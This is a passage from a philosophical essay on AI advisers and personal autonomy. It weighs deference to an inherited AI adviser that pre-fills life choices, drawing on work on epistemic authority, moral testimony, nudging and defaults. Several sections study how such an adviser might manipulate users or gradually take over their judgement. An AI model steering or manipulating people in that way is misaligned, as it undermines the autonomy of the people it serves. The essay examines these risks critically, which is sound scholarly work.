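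*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of legitimacy for political authorities. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that being better at something does not give anyone the standing to demand obedience. These objections matter less for an AI that only gives advice.

Raz himself sets a more important limit on the theory. In an article revisiting the service conception, he requires that the matter be one on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. Some matters fail this condition because deciding them oneself is worth more than deciding them well. Few people, for example, would want a stranger to choose their husband, even if the stranger's judgement were perfectly reliable. If choosing a career is similar, the adviser has no authority over Ines's choice, even if it never makes a mistake. She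 might still want to read its reasons before making up her own mind, and the condition allows this.

Raz's condition leaves open which decisions people should make for themselves, and people will differ on this. Ines may want to choose her own work but not care who chooses her flat, while her cousin feels the opposite. The same list of reserved decisions probably wouldn't suit them both.

### Seventy against ninety

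Where getting the right answer is what counts, simple arithmetic supports Raz. Suppose Ines and the adviser each answer 100 questions with two options. She is right 70% of the time, the adviser is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that a question one of them gets wrong is no harder than usual for the other. On average the answers fall out like this:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
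|---|---|---|
| **Ines right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Ines wrong** | 27 | 3 |

Ines and the adviser disagree on 34 questions, and Ines is right on 7 of those, or about 21%. If she always trusts herself, she gets 70 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 80, and if she always follows the adviser, she gets 90. If she always knew when to override it, she would get 97.

Raz used an argument of this kind to defend pre-emption. Suppose Ines gives the adviser's answer some extra weight but keeps her own when she feels strongly enough. Unless the strength of her feeling is evidence of who is right, she will get fewer answers right than if she always deferred, because she does as well as the adviser when she gives way and worse when she doesn't.

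The advice is right in 27 of the disagreements and she is right in 7, so overriding it on a hunch helps only if she is nearly four times as likely to do so when she is right as when she is wrong. Suppose she has a strong hunch in 4 of the 7 cases and in 5 of the 27. Acting on her hunches would gain four correct answers and lose five, leaving her with 89. If a hunch misled her in only 1 of the 27 cases, she would end up with 93.

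Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. Someone who adds up thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, however small the error. Ines can catch clear mistakes without being a better judge than the adviser. If she faints at the sight of blood and the adviser has no record of it, she should cross out "nursing".

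One practical difference between variants A and B is that when Ines reads the adviser's reasons, she may notice that they don't mention the blood. When she doesn't read them and forms no view of her own, she gets the adviser's 90 but gives up the chance of 93. In variant C she has no answer of her own to compare with the adviser's.

The calculation also makes both of them look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that their errors are independent. Ines learned much of what she knows about work and marriage from the adviser, so she probably shares some of its mistakes. In the extreme case, she is wrong on every question that the adviser gets wrong, and on 20 others. They then disagree only on those 20, and she is wrong each time. When they agree, they are right 87.5% of the time, compared with about 95% if their errors are independent. For the same reason, if everyone in a town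 was raised by the adviser, their agreement with it does not confirm its advice.

An average can also mislead. An adviser that is right 94% of the time on nine questions in ten, and 54% of the time on the rest, is right 90% of the time overall. If the difficult tenth includes careers, Ines, who is right 70% of the time, should trust herself there and follow the adviser on everything else. This calculation also assumes that somebody knows these percentages, that each question has a correct answer, and that Ines loses nothing by having the answer without understanding it. Philosophers have disputed all three assumptions.

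### Knowing whom to trust

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), applied Raz's theory to belief. On her account, another's belief has authority for a person who conscientiously judges that adopting it is more likely to lead to the truth than trying to work out the question alone. That belief then replaces the person's own reasons on the question. Zagzebski regards this deference as compatible with self-government because it starts from the person's own conscientious judgement and can end if the person rejects it on reflection.

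Rosa made such a judgement, but Ines in variant B did not. *Epistemic deferral, gnoseology, and intellectual ethics* (2025) sets a more lenient standard, counting deferral as apt when it succeeds because the person is competent at picking out a reliable source. On this standard, people can usually rely on socially recognised signs of expertise, such as professional roles, and may assume by default that someone who appears in every way to be an authority is one.

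By this standard, Ines may well be entitled to trust the adviser, because official forms are as recognisable a sign of expertise as any. But the forms would look the same if the adviser were mediocre. Signs of expertise help people choose between sources when better sources are more likely to have them, and in her town only one source has them. How much the adviser's long survival adds to the evidence is a separate question.

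Jennifer Lackey, a critic of Zagzebski's theory, objects to pre-emption itself. If an authority's word replaces all of a person's other reasons, she has no basis for recognising that it has told her something monstrous. Lackey would treat experts as advisers and weigh their word with the other evidence. A defender can reply that pre-emption covers only the authority's subject and allows for clear mistakes. A patient who observes these limits can ignore her doctor's views on women's rights, but Rosa has no such safeguard because she resolved to follow the adviser in everything.

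Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine can be an authority in this sense. Zagzebski's definition refers to what the authority believes, and it is doubtful that current AI systems believe anything. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that such systems can still be authorities. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* (2026) describes a similar dispute in medicine. London holds that reliable performance, validated across different conditions, can sometimes matter more than knowing how a system reached its answer. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medical authority also requires theoretical understanding and a practice of justifying decisions.

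London seems to be right about someone who only wants a correct diagnosis, because a more accurate doctor serves that person better than one who understands the theory but is wrong more often. Justification becomes important when conditions change, because a past record supports trust only while new cases resemble old ones. An adviser that can explain its advice gives people a way to check whether they still do. This check matters more for an inherited adviser in variant D than for most advisers. *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning* (2026), a study of trainee mathematics teachers, applied a modest version of this requirement, counting reliance on AI as warranted only if the teacher could give a reason that did not rest on the AI's own confidence.

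Nobody can yet measure how reliable an AI adviser is on moral questions. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) contrasts such advisers with cancer-detection systems, which researchers can test for safety in a restricted task. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. Most relied on ready-made scenarios, and the evaluations focused on whether a model's answers matched human judgements. A 90% score on such a test shows that the model usually agrees with the people who labelled the scenarios, but those people may share a mistake.

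Erler and Müller are more hopeful, and suggest that moral advisers could be certified much as financial advisers are. They point out that examiners already test critical thinking and that universities teach ethics. But an ethics examiner mostly marks how well a student argues, and can give equal marks to two students who reach opposite conclusions. Such a certificate would be useful evidence that the adviser reasons competently, but it would not give Ines the 90% figure used in the calculation.

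### Taking someone's word on right and wrong

Suppose Ines stays because she is unsure whether it would be wrong to move away from her ageing parents. The adviser says it would be, and she believes it with no idea why. She relies on the adviser only for the moral verdict, not for facts about her father's health. Sarah McGrath calls this pure moral deference in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), and observes that it seems odd in a way that deferring about ordinary facts does not. This is puzzling for anyone who thinks that there are moral facts and that some people know them better than others, because it should then be sensible to ask those people.

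Evidence about how people react to moral advice from machines is mixed. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on military decisions, participants often refused to credit a robot adviser with moral understanding, even when its advice matched their own thinking. But *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) cites an experiment in which people rated practical advice from GPT-4o as more moral and trustworthy than advice from the *New York Times* ethics column. Because these reactions vary, a feeling that moral deference is odd can't settle whether it is a mistake.

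In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat and has just realised that eating it raises moral questions. Rather than think about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to draw the right conclusion in similar cases.

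Ines would have the same gap. If her brother asked whether he could leave, or her parents moved in with an aunt, she wouldn't know whether the advice still held. She could ask the adviser again, and as long as it is reliable and available she may never give a wrong answer. Even then, Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, and that understanding puts her in a position to do so. If Ines stays because the adviser tells her to, her parents get her help, but she is not responding to their need as she would if she saw why it mattered.

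Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in work on artificial moral advisers, likewise connect acting morally with the effort of interpreting a situation and noticing what matters in it. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) adds a social version of the worry, objecting that picturing such a system as an oracle with the right answers leaves out moral discussion, through which people are known to improve one another's moral views. If everyone in Ines's town took the oracle's word, they would have less to discuss.

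Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) by pointing out that it is common. People ask friends whether they are being unfair, particularly when they suspect that their own interests are distorting their view. Sliwa argues that some cases seem odd because having to ask reveals a defect the person already had, as when a man has to ask whether he may torture a prisoner. She also holds that acting on moral knowledge from a friend can have full moral worth.

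Her defence fits Ines's question about her parents, because the question is difficult and Ines, who longs to study music, is hardly neutral about it. It fits variant C less well. If Ines cannot tell whether to keep a promise to a neighbour without consulting the adviser, her need to ask also reveals something about her own judgement.

David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) focuses on the people a mistake would harm. His main example is a decision about going to war. A man knows that a friend judges such things more reliably than he does, and that the friend turned out to be right in their past disagreements. If he follows his own judgement anyway, he raises the risk of an unjust war to keep his moral independence, and other people may die as a result. Enoch grants that needing to defer shows a shortcoming, but thinks refusing would be worse.

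On the earlier figures, if 100 people in Ines's position trusted themselves, 30 would reach the wrong moral verdict, compared with 10 if they deferred, and some of the extra mistakes would harm their parents. If the figures are right, that is a strong reason to defer on the moral question. But nobody has such figures for moral advice from present AI systems, and someone who defers without them may raise the risk to others. Enoch's argument is also much weaker where the main risk is to Ines herself, as it largely is in the choice between music and nursing, apart from what she owes her parents.

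### What should I do?

Queloz's argument casts doubt on the remaining assumption, that each question has a correct answer for the adviser to find. He begins with the hope that a language model can fill gaps in its training data because truths fit together. For example, it can infer from "Paris is west of Prague" that Prague is east of Paris. But Queloz draws on value pluralists, who hold that truths about values often do not fit together in this way. Honesty can conflict with kindness, and there is no common unit for weighing one against the other.

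Two conflicting beliefs about values may both be true, whereas at least one of two conflicting beliefs about geography must be wrong. Ines may be right both that she ought to stay for her parents and that she ought to leave for her music, and she will have good reason to regret whichever she gives up. It is therefore harder for a model to infer missing moral truths from the ones it has than to fill in the gaps in a map.

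*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disputes the diagnosis and attributes the failure to the architecture of current AI systems, which it describes as insensitive to systematic structure in every domain. If that is correct, a better-designed adviser might overcome the problem. But Queloz has another argument, which he thinks would hold even if all moral truths formed a tidy system.

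Queloz distinguishes two meanings of "What should I do?" The impersonal question is which course of action the relevant considerations support, and an adviser can answer it. The first-personal question is whether to take that course, given those considerations. Someone may know which option the considerations support, want very much to do something else, and still ask "What should I do?" He argues that only the person who has to act can answer this second question, because the answer depends on what is most important to her in that situation.

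Queloz gives the example of a choice between careers in philosophy and consulting. After a person has weighed all the considerations, the two may remain what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par", meaning that each is better in some respects and neither is better overall, yet tossing a coin would be a poor way to choose. Chang thinks that a person can create a reason by committing herself to one of them. Queloz prefers to say that she discovers something about herself. On Chang's view, no correct answer exists before Ines commits herself, so "right 90% of the time" has no meaning for such a choice. On Queloz's view, there may be something to discover, but only Ines can discover it.

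That last claim seems too strong as a claim about evidence. Friends sometimes see that a person loves music more than her job long before she does, and an adviser with records of Ines's whole life might see it too. Queloz can reply that even an accurate prediction only gives her something to consider. If the adviser predicts that she'll choose music, she still has to decide whether to go.

He also considers someone who, like Rosa, adopts the principle of always doing what the AI recommends. He says she would still have to decide some things for herself, such as when and how to act. This is true but does not show much, because Rosa could ask the AI those questions too, and the few left might matter no more than which pen to use. A person who decides only such things has about as much control over her life as the man in Raz's pit.

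Leuenberger's *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025) argues that the personal nature of deliberation favours generalist advisers over ones that learn each user's own values. A personalised adviser works from what has mattered to Ines so far, so she could easily mistake its output for her own conclusion. A generalist adviser tells her what people in general have reason to do, which makes it obvious that she still has to decide what she will do. Queloz's reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), develops Leuenberger's argument but holds that conflicts among values limit generalist advisers too.

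Both philosophers were writing about AI advisers in general, not inherited ones. The box on Ines's form contains one word, and the form has her name at the top, so the word looks like an answer to the first-personal question rather than a statement of what people in general have reason to do. It looks this way even though the adviser's principles are older than its users, which might make it seem generalist and therefore safer on Leuenberger's argument.

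Ines can fail to ask what matters most to her, so the danger remains even if, as Queloz claims, nobody can hand that question over to someone else. In variant B, she submits the form without judging the question herself, and on Queloz's view the adviser can't judge it for her. She becomes a nurse without anyone having settled whether music mattered more.

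## Defaults, nudges, paternalism and manipulation

A defender of the adviser may say that influence is harmless as long as it is easy to refuse, and Ines can refuse by pressing a key. Much public policy already relies on this claim, since governments and employers often steer people through the design of a form and, when someone complains, reply that people are free to opt out. The claim is also the simplest defence of variant B, in which Ines does not read the reasons.

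### How a default works

This kind of steering is usually called a nudge. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define it as any aspect of the way a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. A nudge must also be cheap and easy to avoid. A canteen nudges its customers if it puts fruit at eye level, but not if it bans cake. The pre-filled box on Ines's form is a default, meaning that it takes effect if she does nothing, and it counts as a nudge if she can easily overwrite it.

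Thaler and Sunstein observed in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003) that defaults would hardly matter to fully rational people, at least when the stakes were high, because such people would find the option that suited them best whatever the default was. Actual people often keep the default.

Part of the reason is the effort of deciding. Pressing a key takes Ines no effort, but it leaves her with an empty box, and working out what to write in it could take her months. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea 2000), a study of American pension savers, draws on psychological experiments in which people were more inclined to put off a decision as it grew more complicated.

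A default can also imply a recommendation. Ines may assume, correctly in her town, that somebody had a reason for putting nursing in the box.

A default can also set a reference point. People tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining its equivalent, so Ines may find it hard to give up a place at the hospital once it is on the form, even if she would never have looked for it herself. Madrian and Shea mention two American states that let drivers choose between full and restricted rights to sue after an accident, with a lower premium for the restricted version. In New Jersey, where the restricted policy was the default, 20% of policies carried full rights, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania, where full rights were the default. The states may differ in other ways, but the gap is very large.

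A critic's objection depends on why Ines keeps the word. If she keeps it because she cannot face the decision, the town has taken advantage of a weakness. If she takes it as advice from a source she has reason to trust, she has responded to evidence, and the critic has to argue that her trust is misplaced.

### How far people move

Madrian and Shea studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its 401(k) retirement savings plan. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically, put 3% of their pay into the plan and invested all of it in a money market fund, which is safe but usually grows slowly. Employees could change these settings or leave the plan at any time. Among employees with 3 to 15 months in the job, 37% of those hired in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with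 86% of those hired in the year after.

The default also held some people back. Of the automatically enrolled group, 61% had exactly the company's settings, which only about 1% of earlier employees had picked for themselves. The average contribution among people in the plan fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Much of that fall came from people joining who would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea calculated that about 12% of the new employees were contributing 3% and would probably have signed up at a different rate without the default. A default of nursing could similarly help a young man who was drifting but lead a musician to give up music.

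The best evidence that people read a default as advice comes from employees to whom the default did not apply. A company made a money market fund the default investment for new hires in its savings plan, but staff hired earlier still had to sign up and choose their own investments. Those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to put their savings in that fund than those who had joined before it. Inertia cannot explain the difference, because both groups had to make an active choice.

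Defaults can last for years. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001), another study of American savings plans, found that half of automatically enrolled savers were still at the default contribution rate and in the default fund after three years. But much of the effect on people's savings seems to wear off. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 people hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic savings policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. A natural extrapolation from the early research would have put the gain at 2.6% of income, but the paper's long-run estimate was 0.6%.

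Part of the gap closed because employees who had not been automatically enrolled raised their contributions on their own. Some employees also left their jobs before they had earned the employer's full contribution, and savers withdrew 42% of balances in cash when they left. Opting out was also more common than earlier work had suggested. Some plans raise each person's contribution every year unless she objects, and an earlier estimate was that about 85% of people accept this. In the 21 such plans that Choi and colleagues examined, 43% accepted the first rise and 29% the third. Acceptance was around 60% in records from Vanguard, a large pension administrator, so the exact rate is uncertain, but in both cases many people refused a default when it began to cost them something.

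That supports the adviser's defender up to a point. Savers can change their minds every month, and a colleague who starts late can catch up by saving more. Ines could leave nursing at thirty, but she could not easily make up the years she would have spent learning to play properly. The savings effect also shrank partly because people changed jobs and spent the money, which has nothing to do with resisting a default.

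Pension defaults are among the strongest nudges measured, and the average nudge probably has a much smaller effect. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 455 effects from 214 publications and reported an average of *d* = 0.45. *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.45 means that about 67 in 100 nudged people score above the average for people who were not nudged. If nudging had no effect, 50 in 100 would. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives slightly lower figures for the same analysis, with 447 effects from 212 publications and an average of 0.43.

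Journals, however, publish successful trials more readily than failed ones. Mertens and colleagues found a moderate bias of this kind. Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) replied in a letter to the same journal that the bias was the main finding, and that no evidence for the effectiveness of nudges remained after a proper correction. Their corrected average effect was about 0.04, which would put 52 in 100 nudged people above the average for people who weren't nudged, instead of 67. Any such correction rests on assumptions about unpublished results. The corrected average also combines interventions as different as calorie labels and pension forms. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive rather than negative.

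In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos used the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies, to include trials that never reached a journal. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the government trials tested letters, emails and reminders, so their average does not estimate the effect of a default such as a pre-filled box.

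None of this research concerns a choice of career, let alone a default that a town has followed for three generations. The pension study does give a hint about whom defaults affect most. Employees who left the default were somewhat more likely than other savers to contribute the maximum of 15%, presumably because the 3% default was so far from what they wanted. Ines, who has long wanted to study music, resembles them. The box's advice would probably have more influence on a classmate who could be content in several jobs and has never thought hard about any of them.

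### Whether easy refusal is enough

Suppose the box does influence Ines a little. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that a nudge can still be a problem when the person is free to refuse. They distinguish the options a person has from the control she has over her own evaluations and deliberation. Rational persuasion leaves that control with her. A nudge that works through inertia or faulty judgement reduces it, because her choice then partly reflects the tactics of whoever designed the form. They suggest that this can be more insidious than open constraint, and imagine that subliminal messages turned out to be highly effective. A government that used them would leave every option available on the same terms as before, yet hardly anyone would think the influence harmless.

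The example refutes the claim that influence is harmless whenever refusal takes little effort. A defender has to say more about what makes refusal easy, as Yashar Saghai did in *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013). On his account, a person can easily resist an influence only if she can notice the pressure and inhibit the tendency it triggers, and her circumstances don't make either hard to do. Subliminal messages are not easy to resist in this sense because nobody can notice them.

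In variant B, Ines passes because the word is in plain sight, she knows where it came from, and she can stop and cross it out. In variant C, where she can no longer decide without the adviser, she may notice the pressure but cannot resist it. The same form would then nudge one citizen and control her neighbour, so nobody could establish that refusal is easy just by counting keystrokes. They would also have to know something about the people who fill in the form. In the pension study, 74% of staff earning under $20,000 stayed on the default, against 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. The low-paid staff may have found the default harder to resist, but they may equally have had less to gain from attending to the plan.

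Saghai's test concerns a person's abilities, so Ines passes it in variant B even though she never uses them. Hausman and Welch could still object that her choice reflects the builders' tactics.

Sunstein thinks it pointless to object to nudging in general, because some choice architecture (the setting in which people choose) is unavoidable. Customs, traditions and even the weather nudge people. In the earlier article, he and Thaler describe the director of a company canteen, who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what people take. She can arrange them in the way she thinks best for the customers, at random, or maliciously, to make everyone as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend the last two.

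But a canteen has to put the food somewhere, whereas Ines's town could leave the box empty. Thaler and Sunstein reply that requiring people to choose is also an arrangement that somebody selects, and that it has its own effects. More employees join a pension plan when they must say yes or no than when they have to sign up, though fewer than under automatic enrolment.

They are right that an empty box would influence people. But their conclusion that paternalism is often unavoidable doesn't follow from their own definition, which makes a policy paternalistic if someone selects it to influence people in a way that will make them better off. A town that left the box empty because it regarded the choice as none of its business would have no such goal. Hausman and Welch accept that something will always influence a choice, but think it matters whether another person is deliberately shaping that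 choice.

An inherited adviser blurs that distinction. Its builders put suggestions in the form on purpose, but their great-grandchildren may keep them only because nobody remembers the form without them. By then the default is much like the customs on Sunstein's list. But it would be odd if a deliberate influence became innocent just because the people responsible for it had died.

In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), Neil Levy defends nudges differently. He argues that many nudges give a person reasons, and denies that nudges generally bypass her reasoning. A default is an implicit recommendation, so someone who accepts it is responding to testimony, as she would be if a friend recommended a dish on a menu. The pension savers who copied a default that did not apply to them fit this description well.

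They also show how such a reason can mislead. Those savers apparently treated a setting as advice, though hardly any of their colleagues had chosen it for themselves and the company may never have meant it as advice. Ines's box is better in this respect because it reflects a real recommendation, but it doesn't show how strong that recommendation is. The word "nursing" would look the same whether nursing had beaten music by a wide margin or by almost nothing, and a friend would normally tell her which. She can find out in variant A by following the link, but in variant B she has a reason, as Levy says, without knowing how good it is.

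### Steering her for her own good

Paternalism means influencing a person for her own good by replacing her judgement of that good with one's own. This is narrower than Thaler and Sunstein's definition, which would also cover a campaign that only gave people accurate information in the hope of improving their lives.

Telling Ines about the shortage of nurses isn't paternalist by the narrower definition, because it leaves the judgement with her. Filling in the box comes closer, because the builders' view of what is good for her prevails if she doesn't form her own. If the builders wrote "nursing" to staff the hospital, they would be using her for other people's benefit, which isn't paternalism but which most people would mind more.

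A request usually removes the paternalism. A smoker who asks a friend to hide her cigarettes cannot complain when the friend does so, because the friend is acting on the smoker's own judgement. Rosa, who studied the adviser and decided to follow it, has made such a request for every form she will ever receive, but Ines has made none. Today's chatbots are less open to the charge of paternalism than Ines's form because, as Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* points out, people generally ask a language model for its recommendations, whereas other recommender systems tend to supply them unprompted.

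A request covers only what the person asked for. If Ines asks what nurses earn and the adviser completes her application, it has gone beyond her question. How long ago she asked also matters. A woman who wanted suggestions at eighteen, when she knew nothing about housing or work, has not clearly agreed to find them on every form at forty.

Leaving the box empty for everyone would not avoid the difficulty. Sunstein argues in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that many people do not want to choose, and that making them do so can override their wishes. If Ines's cousin wants a suggestion and the town withholds it because it thinks deciding will be good for his character, the town is being paternalistic. Letting each person say whether she wants suggestions would respect both cousins. Somebody must still choose a default for those who never say, and an empty box seems the better one.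 A person who wants advice will soon ask for it, but one who would have preferred to decide alone may never realise that a suggestion had steered her.

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure welfare as objectively as possible. By 2008, as Sunstein (2024) recalls, their aim was to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". That standard works for someone who always meant to save for retirement and never got round to it. It gives no clear answer if the nudge shapes the preferences by which the person later judges it. At forty, after sixteen years on the wards, Ines may be glad she became a nurse. But she might be equally glad if the box had said "conservatoire", so her being glad doesn't clearly show that its advice did her good.

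Sunstein acknowledges that some cases are harder for the standard. He says these may call for inquiring directly into people's welfare, or looking at what informed people typically select when they choose actively. Ines's town may no longer have any such people. In their 2003 article, Thaler and Sunstein also proposed preferring the default from which the fewest people opt out. The adviser would do very well on that test, but it would do equally well if everyone in town had stopped reading the forms.

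### Whether the box manipulates her

An honest adviser can still be accused of manipulation. Suppose every reason behind the link is true, and the adviser's principles really do recommend nursing for Ines. Whether the adviser manipulates her by filling in the box depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes decisions. Nothing on Ines's form is secret, and if she knows that people tend to keep defaults, she knows how this one might affect her. But she could easily know where the word came from without realising that finding it already in the box affects her. By this definition, the builders manipulated her if they counted on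 her not realising that, but not if they filled in the box to save people time.

A notice about the default on Ines's form might answer the charge of manipulation without changing her choice. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical end-of-life care directive with some options already selected. The pre-selected options still influenced people who had been told about them. The larger objection to the definition is that some manipulation is open. A man may know that his mother is making him feel guilty so that he will visit, and visit anyway.

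Robert Noggle's account can explain the case of the guilty son. Noggle holds that manipulating someone means trying to influence them by inducing a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to its object, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The son's guilt is faulty if it is greater than his neglect deserves, whether or not he sees what his mother is doing. In Noggle's early work, the influencer's own standards determine what counts as faulty, so someone who sincerely passes on a mistake is not manipulating.

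An honest adviser does fairly well here. It gives Ines no false beliefs, and inertia is perhaps a failure to think rather than a faulty thought. The weight she gives to the word is more doubtful. If the builders expected the box to make nursing seem more settled than their own reasons warranted, they were inducing what they themselves considered a mistake. If they sincerely believed that a sensible young person should accept the suggestion unless she had a strong objection, they were not, even if that belief was wrong.

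Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that a manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing it. This definition covers advertisers who tell no lies and hide nothing. A critic can object that it is too broad, since a nurse who distracts a child with a toy during an injection would seem to be a manipulator. Klenk could accept that the nurse is manipulating the child and say that some manipulation is justified.

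By his test, the link beneath the box counts in the builders' favour but does not clear them. Whether they manipulated Ines depends on what they would have done if showing the reasons first, next to an empty box, had led fewer people to accept the suggestion. They manipulated her if they would have kept the existing box because it got results, but not if they would have changed the form anyway, since that would show they cared whether people saw the reasons.

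On each of these definitions, the answer depends on what the builders intended. Users of a present chatbot can ask its makers, though they may not get a candid answer, but in variant D Ines has no one to ask. She may have to live with a form that is manipulative on one account of its history and merely convenient on another, with no record showing which is true. It seems fairer to judge the form by how it works now, and by whether the people who keep using it care if anyone reads the reasons. The philosopher Philipp Koralus would avoid nudging altogether by having AI systems help people inquire for themselves.

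### Advice that adapts to each person

A pension plan's default is the same for every new employee, whereas the suggestion in the box on Ines's form was chosen for her. In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for this kind of steering. A system collects data about a person, adjusts what she sees, observes how she responds and adjusts again, while also learning from its other users. Yeung argued that such nudges are unusually powerful because they are personal, continuously updated and hard to detect, and that the usual remedy of notice and consent offers little protection against them.

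Saghai's conditions also become harder to meet. With an ordinary default, Ines can compare her form with a friend's and see that both have the same default. If each form is different, she learns little from comparing them. A system that had learned at what time of day she gives in most easily could present the default then, without making the procedure for refusing any harder. Her town's adviser is not described as doing this, but its builders could have designed it to keep learning about its users even though they fixed its principles long ago.

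In *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein describes "choice engines", which use information about a person to recommend what she should choose. He regards personalisation as their main attraction, and his case for them starts from the failures of uniform nudges. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on the people they are meant to help. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use, and in a large sample the average person would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. An intervention that works on average may therefore help few of the people who need it and annoy the rest. A choice engine could leave alone anyone who was managing well.

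These engines partly exist. In 2024 Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and it replied with eight breeds and a line about each. He thought the answer excellent. He had asked for the list, and he still had to choose a dog from it. He imagines an engine that instead displays a single option labelled "Best For You", with the others available to anyone who asks, which is almost exactly Ines's form.

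By his account, choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one might add extra clicks or an "are you sure?" before a bad choice, and a highly paternalistic one might forbid it. Ines's adviser does neither. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome missing information and their own biases. He grants that self-interested or badly informed people might control these engines, and that the engines might deceive or manipulate, and he wants legal safeguards.

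Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a 2026 essay from an organisation that funds technologists, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Sunstein takes from Mill the argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best, but this argument weakens if a machine knows those circumstances better. The essay points to a different argument in *On Liberty*, that judgement is like a muscle and people develop it only by making choices. Someone who buys one car on an engine's advice loses nothing, but if she follows its advice on everything important for ten years, she may still be free to opt out yet lack the developed judgement she would need to do so.

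Cosmos Institute argues that the process would also reinforce itself. The more often the engine outperforms a person, the more reasonable it is for her to defer, and the less practice she gets at deciding for herself. Her preferences come to match its recommendations because earlier recommendations helped form them. The essay calls this "constitutional drift", in which the system gradually takes over setting her priorities and the change feels to her like self-improvement.

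This is a serious argument about variant C, but the essay is more confident than the evidence allows when it claims that a generation raised on choice engines will never learn to evaluate for themselves. No such generation exists, and the essay's evidence is about how students and programmers perform, not about anyone's values. People who delegate one kind of decision may still practise judgement on others, in their friendships or at work. Mill was also complaining about custom in the passage the essay quotes. A young woman who became a nurse in 1850 because the women in her family always had would have got no more practice in choosing than Ines does.

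The essay is stronger on who sets the standard. Sunstein's engines steer people towards what they would choose with adequate information and no behavioural biases, so somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. One of his main examples is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the near future. An adviser could treat Ines's wish to study music as present bias, a young person's enthusiasm that will leave her without a secure old age, and steer her away from it for the sake of her future self. Or it could treat the wish as one of the values it is supposed to serve, and her age, grades and savings do not determine which reading is right.

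Sunstein can reply that people care about different things, and that a good engine would ask Ines how much music matters to her. Her answer might outweigh the forecasts. But she might say that music matters more than anything, and the adviser's records might show that most people who said so at 24 had changed their minds by 35. Someone has to decide in advance whether the adviser should follow her answer or the records. In Ines's town the builders made that decision, and it determined the word in the box.

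## How habit and trust increase reliance

Ines can delete a word from a form with one keystroke. But step 2 of the argument is that the adviser settles many of her choices, so a critic has to explain how advice she is free to refuse every time could end up determining most of what she does.

### "The Whispering Earring"

The best-known illustration of this process is a short story by Scott Alexander (2012), published as the blog post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* and now usually called "The Whispering Earring". It describes a magical earring that whispers advice to its wearer. Its first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it. From then on, its advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself, though not always the best possible, and aims only at her happiness. If she would be happiest doing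 her job badly and spending the rest of the day in bed, it recommends that.

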